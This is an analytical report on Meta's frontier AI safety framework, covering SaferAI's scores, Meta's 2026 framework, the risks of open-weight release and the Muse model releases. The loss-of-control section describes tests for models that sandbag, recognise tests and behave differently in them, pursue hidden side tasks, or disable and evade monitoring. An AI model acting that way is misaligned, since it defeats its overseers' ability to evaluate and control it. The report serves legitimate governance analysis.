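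Governance accounts for most of the gap between Meta's total score and Anthropic's. If Meta had matched Anthropic's 49% for governance and changed nothing else, its total would have been about 30%, above G42's and within three or four points of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If Anthropic had scored 15% for governance, as Meta did, its total would have fallen from 34% to 26%.

Meta could gain some of these points with small additions to its framework. Microsoft got 50% for internal audit, the highest mark of the twelve companies, because it states that its framework is subject to the company's general governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". A similar sentence would add 1.25 points to Meta's total. The framework alone does not show whether Meta already has internal controls that cover AI. If Meta has them, it could gain the points without changing how it works; otherwise,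 the low score reflects a real gap.

Meta's 3% score for culture deserves the least weight, because culture counts for only 2.5% of the total and a policy document is poor evidence of how employees behave. SaferAI looked for leaders who openly acknowledge the risks of AI, habits that keep employees alert to them, and protection for those who speak up. Meta's framework opens with the opportunities of AI and doesn't mention such habits or protection.

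### Why the published scores differ

Several versions of Meta's scores are in circulation:

| | June 2025 | Older table in the study's appendix | Revised study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 33% | 23% | 23% |
| Risk modelling | 69% | 41% | 41% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| Promise to stop development | 90% | 75% | 50% |

A lower mark for the promise to stop development could explain the whole difference between 22% and 21%. Given its weight, lowering the mark by 25 points takes about three points off the dimension and 0.8 points off the total. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic. The appendix table probably still shows scores from July 2025, since its totals for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind match those that Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that month.

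Another discrepancy makes Meta's 27% on risk analysis look closer to the best existing practice than it is. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score about 39%, but Stelling and colleagues give this maximum as 28%, which is OpenAI's own score.

SaferAI produced the June 2025 scores that appear in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. SaferAI updated its ratings continuously, and the institute copied them on 24 June to help its own panel grade the companies.

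Meta's total fell from 26% to 22% in less than four weeks. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having changed their frameworks during the assessment, so Meta's fall must have come from changes in how SaferAI scored it. SaferAI made some criteria stricter, for example by asking for a risk tolerance for "all" risks instead of "most". It also judged the same text more severely. Meta's mark for publishing risk models dropped from 90% to 50%, though the wording of that criterion had not changed.

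These revisions are large relative to the differences people have drawn conclusions from. Meta's reported improvement since 2024 was eight points, and would have been twelve using the June total. Meta's rank was more stable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also lost points on risk modelling, and Meta stayed first on that measure and third overall among the five companies in the June ratings.

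## Meta's 2026 framework and the question of open-weight release

In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework that SaferAI had graded. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the policy under a new name, fills several of the gaps that had lowered Meta's score. SaferAI does not appear to have scored it. The latest revision of the twelve-company study came out on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the date on the new framework, so Meta's 21% applies only to the old one.

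Meta released the framework together with Muse Spark, the first model in the family that succeeded Llama. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that safety measures have to keep pace with more capable models, and that the company now tests how its models behave when they have more autonomy. It says the same standards apply whether a model is open, closed or available only through Meta's servers.

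### Lower thresholds and softer consequences

Under the old framework, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, the wording SaferAI had objected to. Under the new one, a model is high-risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in the outcome.

A model can now reach the critical threshold in two ways. It could contribute substantially to a threat scenario while Meta is still developing it, for instance if someone steals the weights or the model acts on its own inside the company. Or it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot make the planned deployment safe. The framework therefore keeps the old "uniquely enable" wording, but a model can count as critical without meeting it. The framework also separates high and critical risk more clearly than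 before, because high risk is about release and critical risk is largely about what could go wrong before release.

Meta also changed the baseline it compares a model with. The hacking scenarios now require an attack to be much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, so a competitor's dangerous model no longer makes Meta's own look harmless. This answers much of SaferAI's objection. However, the glossary still describes uplift studies as comparisons with people who already have "existing AI models", and a study designed that way would restore the old baseline.

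The consequences of crossing a threshold sound milder:

| Threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

The practical difference is smaller than these labels suggest, since Meta could also resume work under the old framework once it had adequate safeguards. In the new framework's main text, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But the table of thresholds requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not define "acceptable". Managers who wanted to keep training a model could rely on the looser wording.

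The new framework covers more models than the old one, whose glossary included only models that exceeded the best in existence. It applies to any model that Meta trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, or that is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere. The capability test matters because developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so a computing threshold alone would miss a growing number of capable models. According to Fortune (2026), Meta says Muse Spark matches its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

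### Loss of control

SaferAI had marked Meta down for leaving out loss of control and the automation of AI research, both of which the 2026 framework now includes. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant impact, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

Meta focuses on testing before deployment and monitoring during use, rather than trying to list possible disasters. Many of those disasters could happen only if both protections failed. Testing could fail if AI sped up research so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test for them, or if a model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled the monitoring system or learned to evade it.

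Meta begins the assessment with fairly simple tests of whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately change its performance during a test, or pursue a second, conflicting task without doing its main task noticeably worse. A model that passes any of these tests faces harder ones, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evading a monitoring system. If the model could contribute substantially to a loss of control, Meta will do further threat modelling and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These steps begin to supply the assurance processes that the old framework almost entirely lacked.

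Meta gives two example limits for how a model may behave once it has reached the first level. The model must score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. If the second score measures how often a model misbehaves, as the name suggests, a model could misbehave in half the cases and still pass. Meta says these limits may change as its methods improve.

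The framework also explains some of the remaining omissions, after SaferAI criticised Meta for not explaining what it left out. Meta excludes nuclear weapons for now because the main obstacle to building one is getting the material, and a model's expert knowledge would not remove that obstacle. Meta is also studying machines that a model could direct to hurt people, such as swarms of drones. The framework still does not include persuasion among its risks.

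### Numbers, but no risk tolerance

Meta said in 2025 that current tests did not allow fixed numerical thresholds, but it now publishes some. For hacking, Meta begins with simple exercises, each with a single target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. Meta can confirm the high rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms.

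Meta's framework also gives numbers for safeguards, an area SaferAI had found especially vague. For a model above moderate biological risk, Meta gives the example of BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known methods of getting around its refusals. The 40% threshold is low, since up to 60% of such attacks could succeed. Meta could still gain points from SaferAI for this threshold, even if it does little to stop a determined attacker.

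The framework still doesn't fully define Meta's risk tolerance. The hacking outcomes refer to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", but Meta doesn't specify how many deaths or how much money, and it gives no probability for any outcome. Meta still has no fixed testing schedule, though it commits to updating the framework at least every twelve months.

### Who decides and who checks

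Under Meta's 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set a model's risk threshold and decide whether to release the model. The old framework left these decisions to unnamed senior managers. The director is responsible for risk assessments, safeguards and reports, and the Chief AI Officer must provide enough staff, money and computing power for this work.

This is a clear improvement, but it does not make the risk assessment independent, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also has to approve releases. In one passage the director needs that approval, while in another either officer can approve a deployment.

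Meta has a whistleblower policy and says it is developing further rules for reporting breaches of the framework. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, with protection against retaliation. All reports will go to Meta's internal governance function and both officers, so a report about one of the officers would also go to that officer. Meta also promises to identify and respond to incidents, and to report critical ones "as appropriate".

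Oversight has improved less. The internal governance function will periodically review how Meta manages risk, which resembles an internal audit, though Meta does not call it independent. The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", but Meta gives no board committee responsibility for catastrophic risk and does not say that the board can reverse a release decision. Meta also does not commit to an outside audit, and external experts still take part "where appropriate".

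Outsiders will mostly have to rely on the preparedness reports that Meta promises to publish for each frontier release, open or closed. Each report is to give test results before and after safeguards, explain the decision to release the model, and describe how much access outside evaluators had. Meta may remove trade secrets but will try to explain why. It must update a report if circumstances change its assessment, for example when it makes a closed model open. These reports could supply the testing details missing for Llama 4.

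### The Future of Life Institute's later grades

In December 2025, before the new framework, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D and a score of 1.10, up from 1.06 the previous summer, and ranked it sixth of eight companies. The institute found that the companies below the top three had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks, and governance structures such as whistleblowing policies.

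Meta rose to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute lists the rise among its main findings but does not explain it. The new framework is a likely cause, because it addresses all three gaps the institute had named in December.

The rise in rank may still reflect only a small improvement. In December, xAI was fourth with 1.17 and the Chinese developer Z.ai was fifth with 1.12, so Meta was 0.07 points behind fourth place. xAI's fall to seventh by July would alone have moved Meta up to fifth, and Meta would then have needed only to overtake Z.ai to reach fourth.

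### What open-weight release does to safeguards

None of SaferAI's four dimensions is about how a company releases its models. Two companies with identical frameworks would get the same score even if one kept its models on its own servers and the other let anyone download them. Yet open-weight release disables many of the safeguards for which SaferAI gives points:

- Meta cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers, or block a user who misuses it.
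- Filters that check questions and answers on Meta's servers do not protect a downloaded copy unless whoever runs it chooses to install them.
- Meta can stop offering a dangerous model, but cannot withdraw the copies people already have.
- Protection against theft is useful only until the release, because afterwards nobody needs to steal the weights.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should last longer, because they would then have to teach the model what it never learned. Meta says it filters the training data for its models, but the framework doesn't require it to.

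Meta argues that openness also makes models safer, because outsiders can inspect them and assess their capabilities. Zuckerberg made a broader case in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), calling a balance of power the foundation of safety and warning against concentrating control of AI in a few institutions. Inspection is a benefit, especially for a company that commits to so few outside checks, but most of it happens after release, when researchers who find a danger can only warn the public.

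Another developer of open models, Thinking Machines Lab, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same benefits. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports, while giving defenders time to prepare. The lab assesses both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Meta's framework includes part of this approach. For a model with strong hacking abilities, Meta will study whether attackers or defenders gain more and consider giving defenders special access, but the framework does not require a staged release.

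The new framework is much stricter about open release than the old one. Meta now promises to stress-test the safeguards of open models too, and says the tests will account for attackers who can retrain the model. Before publishing weights, it will also train a test version on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable others could make the model in those subjects.

Taken literally, these rules would keep many dangerous models closed. If a model is high-risk without safeguards, Meta may publish its weights only if the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, even against people who can retrain the model. That is very hard to achieve with refusals alone.

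### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judges the model's remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its assistant. A second report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers a version in which several AI agents work on a problem together. Meta found that this did not change the model's risk thresholds.

Since then, Meta has released both open and closed models. In August, it released Muse Glimmer openly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In October, it launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it is keeping closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

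Muse Wonder's test results would also have made an open release difficult under the framework. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Meta can keep those safeguards in place when the model runs on its own servers.

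On 15 October, Meta published the weights of an open model much larger than Muse Glimmer. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the open release, and says it met the thresholds for release under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The announcement does not explain whether that framework is a new version of the April one or the same framework under another name.

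It also does not say whether Muse Spark Open was below the high threshold before Meta added safeguards or only afterwards. This matters more for an open model than it might for a closed one, because anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can try to train the safeguards away. Meta published some results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Its April framework had promised reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not clearly require publication before the weights are released. If the report on an open model comes out after the weights, it can still show whether Meta followed its rules, but it is too late for anyone to object to the release.
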